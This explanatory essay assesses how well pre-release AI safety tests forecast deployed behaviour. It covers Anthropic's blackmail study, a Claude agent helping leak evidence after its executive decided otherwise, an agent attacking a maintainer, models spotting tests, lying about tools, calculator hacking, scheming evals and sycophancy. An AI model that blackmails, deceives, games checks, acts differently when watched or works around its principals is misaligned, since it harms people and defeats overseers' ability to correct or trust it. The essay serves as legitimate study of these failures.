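Anthropic confirms in its post that the researchers kept revising their prompts to make harmful behaviour more likely. Keeping the scenarios that worked biases any estimate of frequency, but chance doesn't explain the result. Suppose a model would blackmail Kyle in 1% of runs whatever the wording, and researchers tried 200 wordings 100 times each and kept the one with the most blackmail. That wording would produce more than six cases in 100 only about 1.4% of the time. To reach 96, the researchers must have found conditions that change what the model does.

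The revisions also can't explain the results for other companies' models. The researchers had tuned the prompts on Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4, and the effect carried over to other models more strongly than they expected. However, the 16 models count as fewer than 16 independent pieces of evidence, because developers train them on much of the same text from the internet.

The results give mixed support to Sacks's claim that the models were following instructions. GPT-4.1's behavior fits the claim, since it blackmailed Kyle in 80% of runs when it had an assigned goal to defend and almost never without one. But Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell only from 96% to 86% when it had no goal to defend. When the researchers added explicit rules, including one against using people's personal affairs as leverage, Opus 4's rate fell to 37%, but in those runs it was breaking a direct instruction.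 GPT-4o usually did not blackmail anyone when given the same emails, so blackmail was not the only possible response. However, a less capable model may have failed to notice that it had leverage.

Defenders of the study reply, mostly fairly, that it claimed only that such behaviour is possible. But Anthropic also wrote that the consistency across different developers' models pointed to "a more fundamental risk" from AI agents, and it advised caution about giving current models sensitive information with little human oversight. That advice depends on at least a rough view of how likely the harm is.

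### Retraining and the score of zero

Anthropic reported in May 2026 that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had scored perfectly on the test, never resorting to blackmail. In *Teaching Claude why*, the company says it thinks the problem lay in Claude 4's training for good behaviour, which was nearly all ordinary chat with no examples of a model using tools to act on its own. It thinks this training was enough for a chatbot but not for an agent. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) quotes the researchers as blaming internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself.

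This explanation supports both sides. If the model was repeating a plot from science fiction, critics can say it will misbehave only when real situations resemble that plot. But the contrived test also exposed a weakness in the training that applied to every task in which Claude acted as an agent.

The repair took several attempts. The researchers first trained a model on scenarios much like the test, using examples in which it had not misbehaved. Its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%, averaged over three kinds of scenario. When they rewrote the examples to include the model's reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to 3%. They then got the same improvement with a twenty-eighth as much text, using quite different material in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The model retrained on this material also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

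That difference matters because a developer can train a model to pass a test without making it safer in other situations. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on artificial scenarios of this type, but misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models in situations unlike its training.

Even the perfect scores may overstate how safe the models are. Willison quotes the system card for Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic declined to report full results from an expanded version of the test. The model so often wrote that it was being tested that the company did not trust its behaviour to represent what it would do in a real situation of that kind. Opus 4 blackmailed far less when it wrote that it was in a test, so a score of zero from a model that recognises the test could reflect better values or only that recognition. Later models may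 also have been trained on text about the scenario, since the code and the news coverage are public.

In July 2026 some of the same researchers published new failures in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026). In their simulations, models secretly altered research work, helped a user conceal fraud, mislabelled transcripts and coached a person to disclose confidential information. In the research scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one, while ten other models never did so in a combined 200 runs. Gemini also suspected a test most often, in 12 of its 20 runs. Lynch and colleagues warn that they were searching for interesting failures and had tailored some details to particular models, so a low rate may only mean that they had not found the right scenario for that model.

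One of these failures involved Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models with perfect scores on the blackmail test. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) reports that Claude, working in a fictional version of Anthropic, found conflicting safety results for a new model. A simulated Dario Amodei told it he had decided to go ahead with the release. Claude said it respected his decision, then helped a junior employee leak the evidence. It had been instructed to do the right thing "even when it's hard", so it is debatable whether it disobeyed. Either way, its perfect score on the blackmail test had not ruled out its working around its employer.

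Testing, more than publication, led to the retraining. Anthropic found the behaviour while assessing Claude 4 and could have retrained its models without telling anyone. Publication let outsiders examine the method and warned other developers whose models had the same fault. Anthropic's account of the repair covers only Claude, so it doesn't show whether those developers acted on the warning.

### What a year of silence can show

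Sacks's remark that nobody had seen this behaviour in the wild bears most directly on whether the study predicted anything. The lack of reported cases is stronger evidence if there were many chances for blackmail to happen and for somebody to report it.

Let n be the number of real situations that resemble the test, in which an agent faces a serious threat to itself or its goal, knows a damaging secret and sees no better way out. Let r be the share of those situations in which it attempts blackmail, and d the reporting rate. Each situation then leads to a public report with probability r × d. If the situations are independent, the chance that none of them leads to a report is

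(1 − rd)ⁿ ≈ exp(−n·r·d)

Suppose that agents attempt blackmail in 1% of such situations. The table shows the chance of complete silence.

| Qualifying situations (n) | 0.5% of cases reported | 5% reported | 50% reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 61% | 0.7% | practically zero |

If the true blackmail rate were 1% and 5% of cases were reported, there would almost certainly be no reports after 100 situations, so Sacks's observation would be almost no evidence against that rate. After 10,000 situations, a lack of reports would be very unlikely, and the same observation would come close to refuting the 1% rate.

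Nobody has published a figure for n. When the study appeared, Anthropic wrote that most people still used AI through chat, where a model usually cannot search a mailbox or send email. It also thought the study's exact scenarios were unlikely to occur. Agents have spread since then. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the programming library matplotlib, wrote that the software behind OpenClaw, a popular kind of agent, was already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers, but n is the number of situations, which could be much smaller or larger. If there were 200,000 computers and one in 1,000 had produced a situation like Kyle's, n would be 200, and silence would be about 90% likely at the 1% and 5% rates. If one in ten had, n would be 20,000, and the chance of silence would be less than one in 20,000. Both fractions are invented, and no published evidence favours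 one over the other.

The reporting rate is just as uncertain. People who give in to blackmail usually do so to keep a secret, and a company might not want its customers to know that its email agent had threatened a manager. But a real case would be major news, and anyone other than the victim who saw one would have good reason to report it.

The lack of reports is stronger evidence against a high rate of blackmail than against a low one. If real agents blackmailed people 96% of the time, as Opus 4 did in the test, the chance of seeing no reports would fall below 5% after about 60 qualifying situations, even if only one case in 20 were reported. So after a year without a report, either such situations are rare, or agents in them seldom act as Opus 4 did, or hardly anyone reports what happens. By April 2026, there was enough evidence to reject the 96% as a forecast for ordinary offices, although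 Anthropic had not offered it as one.

The retraining complicates the inference further, because the study's warning may have been a self-defeating forecast, one that leads to a fix and so prevents the harm it predicted. If the new training worked, it lowered r for Claude models from October 2025 onwards, and the original finding could explain some of the lack of reported cases since then. The retraining can't explain the lack of reports in the preceding months, when people were still using the models that had failed the test.

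In February 2026, two months before Sacks spoke, Shambaugh rejected code that an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun had submitted to matplotlib. The agent researched his background and published an article accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. In his account, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh connects the attack with Anthropic's tests and calls it a first-of-its-kind case of misaligned behaviour in the wild. Lynch and colleagues likewise call it a real-world warning sign and an attempt to coerce him into changing his mind.

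It was not blackmail in the usual sense, because the agent held no secret over Shambaugh and published its accusations without first threatening to. When he wrote his account, he did not know who ran the agent, which model it used or what personality its owner had given it. He thought it more than likely that no human had told it to attack him, but he could not be sure. As far as the public record shows, Sacks was right if he meant blackmail in the strict sense, but there was already a plausible example of the broader behaviour the study examined, in which an agent chooses to harm someone who stands in the way of its goal.

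We can't estimate from one such report how many cases of blackmail went unreported. An article attacking someone by name is public from the start, and the victim has a reason to answer it. Blackmail works only while the secret is kept, so a much smaller share of blackmail cases is probably reported.

### Did publication alarm people?

Some of the coverage was alarming. Zeff's report for TechCrunch, *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail* (2025), mentioned the simulated environment in its text but not in its headline. Other reporters included the test conditions. Fortune (2025), for example, quoted the researchers' warning that they had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and that real workplaces offer more alternatives.

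The study drew the most attention eight months after it came out, in February 2026, when the campaign group ControlAI shared a clip of Daisy McGregor, Anthropic's UK policy chief, describing the tests at a conference. Asked whether the model had been ready to kill someone, she said yes. The clip had 3.7 million views on X, according to Green. NDTV (2026) then reported that Claude had gone "rogue" and planned the murder of an engineer, and called the old results a startling new revelation. In the experiment, the possible victim was a fictional executive, and the model cancelled a call for help in a scenario that Anthropic had described as highly improbable. McGregor contributed to the confusion by answering yes to a question that needed a more careful reply.

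Commentators also misreported the study in ways that made it sound worse. The researchers had given Alex full access to the company's mail, but Betsy Atkins, who chairs an advisory board for Google Cloud, said on the Fox Business programme that every one of the models had "burrowed into systems they were not authorized to get access to".

Incident records can also spread alarm. In March 2026 the OECD's *Claude AI's Hypothetical Endorsement of Harm Sparks Safety Concerns* (2026) logged a conversation in which Claude, answering a user's hypothetical question, gave a logical justification for killing a human who stood in its way. Elon Musk called the exchange troubling, and it spread widely on social media. Nobody was harmed. The public can learn about as much about real use from an entry like this as from a stress test, but the entry lacks the test's controls and its 100 runs.

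View counts and headlines measure how much attention the blackmail study got, but not whether it changed anyone's mind. A proper test would show the results to a random half of a group and compare the two halves' opinions afterwards, but nobody appears to have published one. The nearest evidence comes from polls. Zvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, relays figures from the pollster David Shor, who found in September 2026 that the importance voters attached to AI had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year. That was the week after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning, and it followed the agent break-ins of the summer. Shor also found that 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, yet AI ranked 22nd out of 39 issues. The timing suggests that the break-ins and the resignation moved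 people more than the blackmail study had, although such polls can't separate one cause from another.

A finding can also alarm people without informing them. The 96% figure is alarming if a reader takes it to be the chance that an office assistant will turn to blackmail, but it carries almost no information about that chance. Anthropic's engineers learned from the same figure that training which worked for chat had failed for agents, and they changed the training. Publications can correct the public's misreading by stating the test conditions along with the number, as The Next Web did in May 2026 when it wrote that the 96% "is not a real-world prevalence rate". Withholding the result would also have prevented the misreading, but outsiders would have lost information about the conditions in which models fail.

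Critics have continued to raise both objections since July 2026. When the new simulations appeared, Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that researchers can "set up these scenarios so that they have a particular outcome", and that Anthropic seems to have an incentive to present language models as very dangerous. Summerfield's group made the same point about design, and it applies fairly strongly to a model told to do the right thing even when it's hard. The lead researcher, Aengus Lynch, accepted that the model's motives in that scenario may have been ethical but still described its behaviour as "clearly an example of AI out of control". That description is much stronger than the caveats in his own paper.

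Sacks has opposed compulsory testing as well as alarming publications. In August 2026 he called the proposed body for testing models before release a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences, and predicted that it would slow American companies while China raced ahead. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reports the remark approvingly. By September, after the summer's break-ins, he was saying that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". But he also held companies responsible for controlling their models. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* quotes him as saying, "If you can't control it, then don't do it." A company that accepts this duty has to find out under what conditions it would lose control of a model, which it can hardly do without building scenarios in which the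 model might misbehave.

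## How well do tests before release forecast behaviour after it?

A stress test such as the blackmail study can show that a model fails under some conditions. To learn whether tests can also forecast how often a model will fail in ordinary use, researchers have to make a forecast before release and compare it with what happens afterwards. Researchers at OpenAI have published the most direct attempt so far. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 ways, then measured how often it did.

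### Replaying real conversations

Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers fix the instructions for a grader, which is another language model, and use it to count the replies that show each listed misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate after release.
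5. If the company releases the model, the researchers run the same grader on its real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

The simulation covers only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how the user would have responded. In early trials, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. More than half came from two weeks of GPT-5.4 use. Eleven of the 20 categories are kinds of forbidden content, such as hate. The other nine mostly concern dishonest or evasive behaviour, such as claiming to have finished a task that the model hasn't done. The study included only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excluded business accounts, developers' use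 of the API, the coding tool Codex and any conversation with an attached file.

The team made only the GPT-5.4 forecasts without knowing the outcome, and its forecasts for earlier models were retrospective. It filed its first GPT-5.4 forecasts with a public registry in early March, which it says was just before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic, filed revised forecasts on April 20, and first looked at the outcomes on April 21. The revised forecasts were therefore blind, but the team completed them after the release.

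### What the forecasts got right

The team compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test that uses real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. The test covers nine kinds of forbidden content. In 13 cases, the actual rate of one of these kinds changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%).

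Thirteen cases is a small sample. The two methods disagreed in five of them, and the simulation was right each time. But three of those five concerned extremist content, for which Challenging Prompts produced no failures in any model. The test therefore could not predict whether failures would rise or fall, which Williams and colleagues count as a miss. Without extremist content, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven. Counting the misses is still fair, because extremist content in real conversations rose more than fivefold from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 while the test result stayed at zero. When small changes are also included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

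Forecast and observed rates were also strongly correlated (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale) across 60 pairs of category and release. However, some misbehaviours are always far more common than others, so any method that roughly identifies the common ones will produce a high correlation. In GPT-5.4, for example, presenting information as fact when the model's own reasoning indicated otherwise was about 70 times as common as producing extremist content. Calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for the assumption that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2.

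The clearest success was in forecasting "lying about tools", where the model misstates what a tool returned or invents a result. GPT-5.2 did this in 65 of every 100,000 replies. OpenAI forecast a rate of 198 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4 and later observed 207. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the median error across all the forecasts as a factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, a true rate of ten in 100,000 would be forecast as 15 or about seven.

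### What they got wrong

The team had also predicted that the simulation would be more accurate than simply assuming that a new model will misbehave as often as the old one. The simulation was no better on average (p = 0.66), although it was closer in 11 of the 20 categories. If the two methods were equally good, the simulation would do at least this well about two times in three.

The scoring rule penalises a forecast more heavily the less probable it made the observed count. Let a be the new model's actual rate, o the old model's rate and f the forecast, all per 100,000 replies. For rates this low, the simulation's extra penalty, compared with assuming no change, is approximately

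a × ln(o/f) − (o − f)

A positive result means the simulation did worse. The result is about −97 for lying about tools, where the simulation did well. For fabricated facts, the old rate was 268, the forecast 127 and the actual rate 322, which gives about +99. The result is about +56 for calculator hacking, in which a model does sums with its browser tool while acting as if it were searching. The other 17 categories nearly cancel out, so these three largely determine the overall comparison. The rule also gives more weight to common misbehaviours, so missing the rate of fabricated facts by a factor of 2.5 counted against the simulation more than missing the rate of calculator hacking by a factor of 21.

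The team at first miscopied the old rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 268. This made the no-change assumption look worse and the simulation look better by comparison; with the error, p was 0.20. The team also found a mistake in its handling of Challenging Prompts. After that correction, the simulation still estimated the rates better than Challenging Prompts did (p = 0.047), but the team does not treat this result as confirmation because it made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

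Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed most. In the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was more accurate than the no-change assumption in eight. This comparison favours the simulation, because it includes only categories where the no-change assumption was wrong by at least that factor. Before release, a developer cannot know which categories those will be and can only select categories by their forecasts. In eight categories, the forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's actual rate by a factor of at least 1.5. The table gives the rates for these eight per 100,000 replies.

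| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Reasoning that it is in a test | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
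| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate moved in the forecast direction in the first five. In the last three, the forecast was for an improvement but the model got worse, which is the more dangerous kind of error. The 92% figure is better partly because it compares two simulated rates, one for each model, so a constant error in the simulation cancels out.

### The calculator error

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The team later ran its automated audit on a simulation of that release and detected the behaviour, so running the audit before release would have warned OpenAI. This is encouraging but limited evidence that the audit works, because the researchers knew of no other new kind of misalignment in these releases. They found no new kind of misalignment in GPT-5.4's real conversations. With about 700,000 conversations, they could expect to notice a behaviour that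 occurred in at least about three of every 100,000, if the audit caught anything that appeared ten times or more.

For GPT-5.4, however, the forecast rate of calculator hacking was about a twentieth of the true rate. In a service that produces ten million replies a day, the forecast would be 170 cases a day and the true number would be 3,520.

There are two possible sources of such an error. The simulation may not reproduce the conditions in which the real model runs, or users may talk to the new model differently from the old one. To separate them, the team also had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. Call the resulting rate s. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

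35.2 / 1.7 = (35.2 / s) × (s / 1.7) ≈ 21

The first ratio compares real and simulated replies to the same kind of traffic, so it measures the flaws in the simulation. The second compares simulations on new and old traffic, so it measures the change in what users asked. Williams and colleagues found that this change caused an error of at most about 2.5 times in every category. For calculator hacking, s can therefore be at most about 4.3, and the flaws in the simulation must cause an error of at least eightfold.

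The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that ran the simulation and the software that runs ChatGPT, which they have since fixed. If they are right, the worst errors came from an engineering fault and should shrink, but confirming this will take a new forecast for a new release.

The effect of changing traffic may not stay small. The four models had broadly similar abilities, and people used them in similar ways. A model with a major new ability might attract requests that no old conversation contains. The median change in misbehaviour rates while a model was in service was also larger than the median change from one model to the next, though OpenAI was adjusting the models' standing instructions during that time. As a remedy, the team suggests replaying only the most recent conversations.

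### A developer grading its own forecasts

OpenAI supplied the models, the conversations, the grader and the analysis, and outsiders can't check the private data. The team deserves some credit for registering its hypotheses and reporting that the main one failed, and for publishing two corrections that weakened the case for its method.

A less obvious problem is that the same grader, GPT-5 Thinking, labelled both the simulated replies and the real ones. If it missed half of all hateful replies, it would halve both the forecast and the outcome, and the comparison would not reveal the error. The comparison therefore shows how well the grades of simulated replies predict the grades of real ones. The researchers had validated the graders in earlier work, but they warn that grading for deception often depends on a model revealing what it is doing in its written reasoning. Later models may reveal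 less.

This study also measured misbehaviour in chats, not harm. The grader counts a reply that helps with violent crime once, whether the user was idly curious or planning an attack, and nobody checked what users did next. The forecasts leave out severity. They also don't cover uses where an agent can do damage directly, because the main study excluded them.

### Could the models tell that they were being tested?

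Deployment simulation might also improve on ordinary tests because it is harder for models to recognise as a test. The team gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 complete records of the model's work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy classed 98.9–100% of the records from traditional tests as tests. It also classed 5.38% of real conversations as tests and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of simulated ones. It mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

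These figures measure whether a model can spot a test when asked to, not whether it notices unprompted. To measure unprompted noticing, the team searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning. The model explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from alignment tests, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. When the team simulated use by replaying real conversations, the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones on every measure. Replaying real conversations therefore removes most of the clues that the model is being tested, at least in ordinary chat.

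### Agents and simulated tools

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on things outside the conversation. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls to tools that read files, change them or contact other computers. The researchers can't run an unreleased model on live systems because it could damage them. They also usually can't restore those systems to their state at the time of the original conversation.

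Instead, Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They worked from about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex. To make the responses realistic, they gave the simulating model the original record, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A third model then compared a real and a simulated version of the same work and had to pick the real one. Without these resources, the simulated version passed as real 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the judge were guessing.

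This is a good result for realism, but the judge was based on GPT-5.4, the same model that generated the tool responses, so it may have missed flaws in them. A better check was to have GPT-5.4 redo its own work in the simulation, where its misbehaviour rates were close to those in the real records. That tests the simulation's fidelity but doesn't forecast a new model's behaviour.

OpenAI has since used the method on newer models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that OpenAI found more misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5, including attempts to get round restrictions, though at a low absolute rate. OpenAI also reports simulating more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks with GPT-6 Astra, which received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both findings come from simulations, and without the fifth step nobody can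 say how accurate they were.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can replay public ones such as WildChat, a set of about a million conversations that volunteers had with older versions of ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat results correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time.

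*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this to five OpenAI models, and 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a common failure from a very rare one, but not to tell whether a failure will happen once or five times in 10,000 replies.

Estimates were much less accurate for six categories related to agents' work, such as lying about tools and fabricating facts. Sheahan and Carroll report errors there about 37 times as large as in the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of only a factor of 3.6 across all the misalignment categories, which include these six. Presumably they calculated the two averages differently and a few estimates were extremely far off. The lower accuracy is easy to explain, since about two thirds of the conversations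 they sampled had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

They then used WildChat to compare 15 models from four developers. Each model answered 10,000 prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether anything in each answer was misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores on Petri, a stress-testing tool from Anthropic that generates long artificial conversations meant to draw out serious misbehaviour, such as deception or resistance to oversight. The WildChat and Petri rankings agreed on which model was better in 53 of the 55 pairs.

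The agreement suggests that a contrived stress test can rank models much as everyday prompts do. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. The first is that both methods measure general safety, so models that behave well in ordinary chats also tend to behave well when the stakes are high. The second, which they call more cautious, is that ordinary faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, drive much of Petri's overall score. If so, we would learn little from Petri's ranking about the rare, serious failures it was built to find. They don't know which explanation is right. Comparing the models only on Petri's most serious failures would help to decide.

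There are other reasons for caution. An OpenAI model judged OpenAI's models, and Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that it may have been "marking its own homework". Switching to a different judge, o3, hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. They also had to use release dates to infer some of the model names on the Petri chart. If newer models do better on both measures, release date alone could explain much of the agreement.

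### An early-warning test that gave little warning

Some tests are meant to give early warning of a danger by measuring an ability that a model would need first. Apollo Research checked how well its own early-warning tests for scheming had worked. A model schemes when it secretly pursues a goal that conflicts with what its developers or users want. In May 2024, Apollo built tests of two abilities that scheming seems to require, reasoning about oneself and keeping track of what other people know. In December it published tests of scheming itself. It later ran 22 models on both sets, 100 times per test.

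Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) reports that the easy versions of its early tests, which included hints, were somewhat useful as predictors, while the hard versions had no predictive value or were misleading. In one task, the model had to write an email containing a word that a safety filter was blocking. Without a hint, even very capable models often didn't check whether something was altering their output, and scored zero. A developer who waited for a good score on that test before worrying about scheming might have waited too long.

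Apollo calls the level of reliability clearly insufficient for high-stakes decisions and recommends testing directly for the dangerous ability where possible. It also describes its analysis as less rigorous than a published paper. The study compares one set of tests with another and doesn't measure behaviour in use. But if a test can't forecast the results of a closely related test seven months later, it probably won't forecast real use any better.

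### Failures too rare to appear in a test

OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happened once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one case. If it contained none, the rule of three would put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about three in a million, which is 30 times the true rate.

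Several groups have tried to estimate how likely such failures are without running millions of trials. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so a question it refuses 99,999 times may get a dangerous answer on the next attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the chance of a dangerous answer to each question in a test set, often by calculating the probability the model assigns to a particular dangerous answer. They then look at how quickly the highest of these chances grows as the set gets larger.

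If p(n) is the chance of a bad answer to the riskiest of n questions, they find that −ln p(n) tends to fall by a constant proportion each time n grows tenfold. With invented numbers, the forecast works like this:

| Number of questions | −ln p | Chance of a bad answer to the riskiest question |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | about 1 in 460 |
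| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | about 1 in 60 |

A developer who asked each of the first 1,000 questions once would almost certainly see no failure, but could still forecast that 100,000 questions would include one that causes a failure about once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested this kind of forecast on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is useful for planning, but a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. The "true value" came from a larger set of questions written by the same language model, not from a real release. The method also assumes that users will ask the same kinds of questions as the testers, but the researchers note that real attackers change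 their questions when the first ones fail.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) later estimated the small chances of harmful answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition would take. They altered a model's internal workings to produce an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then collected its answers and corrected for the alteration. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a case.

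A single pass through a test can miss much of a model's harmful behaviour. When researchers took one answer to each of 313 harmful requests from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they took 10,000 answers to each, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Small changes in wording also greatly changed the chance of a harmful answer. The chance was about one in eight million when the researchers asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 28% when they asked for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances".

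Angell and colleagues also used 30% of a set of reworded requests to forecast the worst risk in the other 70%, with good accuracy. They split the set at random, so rewordings of the same request could end up in both parts, which makes the task easier than forecasting what the public will ask. Their method needs access to a model's internal workings, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

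Models that look equally safe can still differ in how often they produce rare failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates its samples on the kinds of input where models tend to fail, and found that the estimated failure rates of models with over 99.9% accuracy differed by a factor of up to 2.4. Scoring such estimates is also difficult, as the calculator error showed. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring method for very small probabilities.

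The newest of these methods can test commercial models without access to their internals. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) break a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. If one prompt in ten produces a long answer, one in ten of those produces a very long answer, and one in ten of those an extremely long one, the probability of an extremely long answer is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. At each stage the researchers search near the prompts that produced the longest answers, so they need far fewer trials. With as few as 200 trials, they could estimate how often a model would produce excessively long answers. They tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 this way.

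However, the prompts came from a mathematical procedure that strings words together, not from users. Eshra and colleagues warn that their probabilities are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. To study rare failures under realistic conditions, Williams and colleagues suggest replaying real conversations, oversampling those most likely to go wrong, and then correcting for the oversampling. Even that would miss failures that arise only from abilities the old model lacked, because no earlier conversation would call for those abilities.

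## Which failures do tests before release miss, and why?

Tests can miss rare failures because nobody can run enough trials to see them. Tests also miss common failures. For example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, in April 2025 and withdrew the new version within days because it was too eager to please.

### A failure that no test looked for

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short note written just after the withdrawal, OpenAI admitted that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. Sycophancy here means telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI gave a fuller account on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The updated model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

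OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their replies and making high-scoring replies more likely. The update combined several changes, each of which had looked good separately. One of them added scores based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the effect of the main score, which had limited sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them, so the ratings probably made the problem worse.

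Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard test questions, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company's expert testers, who talk to each new model, did not name sycophancy as a problem, but some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users.

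OpenAI acted on good test results despite the unease of a few experts, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial missed the failure even though real people talked to the real model and the failure was not rare. OpenAI judged such trials by users' ratings, their preferences between two replies, and how much they used the model. An overly agreeable model is likely to do well on all of these. The company had also just used the same kind of rating to train the model, so the trial had the same bias as the training, and a larger trial would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the same wrong result.

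The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and complaints had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Real use revealed the fault in about three days, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and OpenAI has not published an estimate of how many people the update harmed. The company's tests had also not kept up with the use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI acknowledged it had not seen as much a year earlier.

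Published safety tests have similar gaps. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and sorted them by the kind of risk they test for.

| What the benchmark looks for | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Known risks, with test cases fixed in advance | 170 | 81% |
| New forms of a risk that researchers only partly understand | 33 | 16% |
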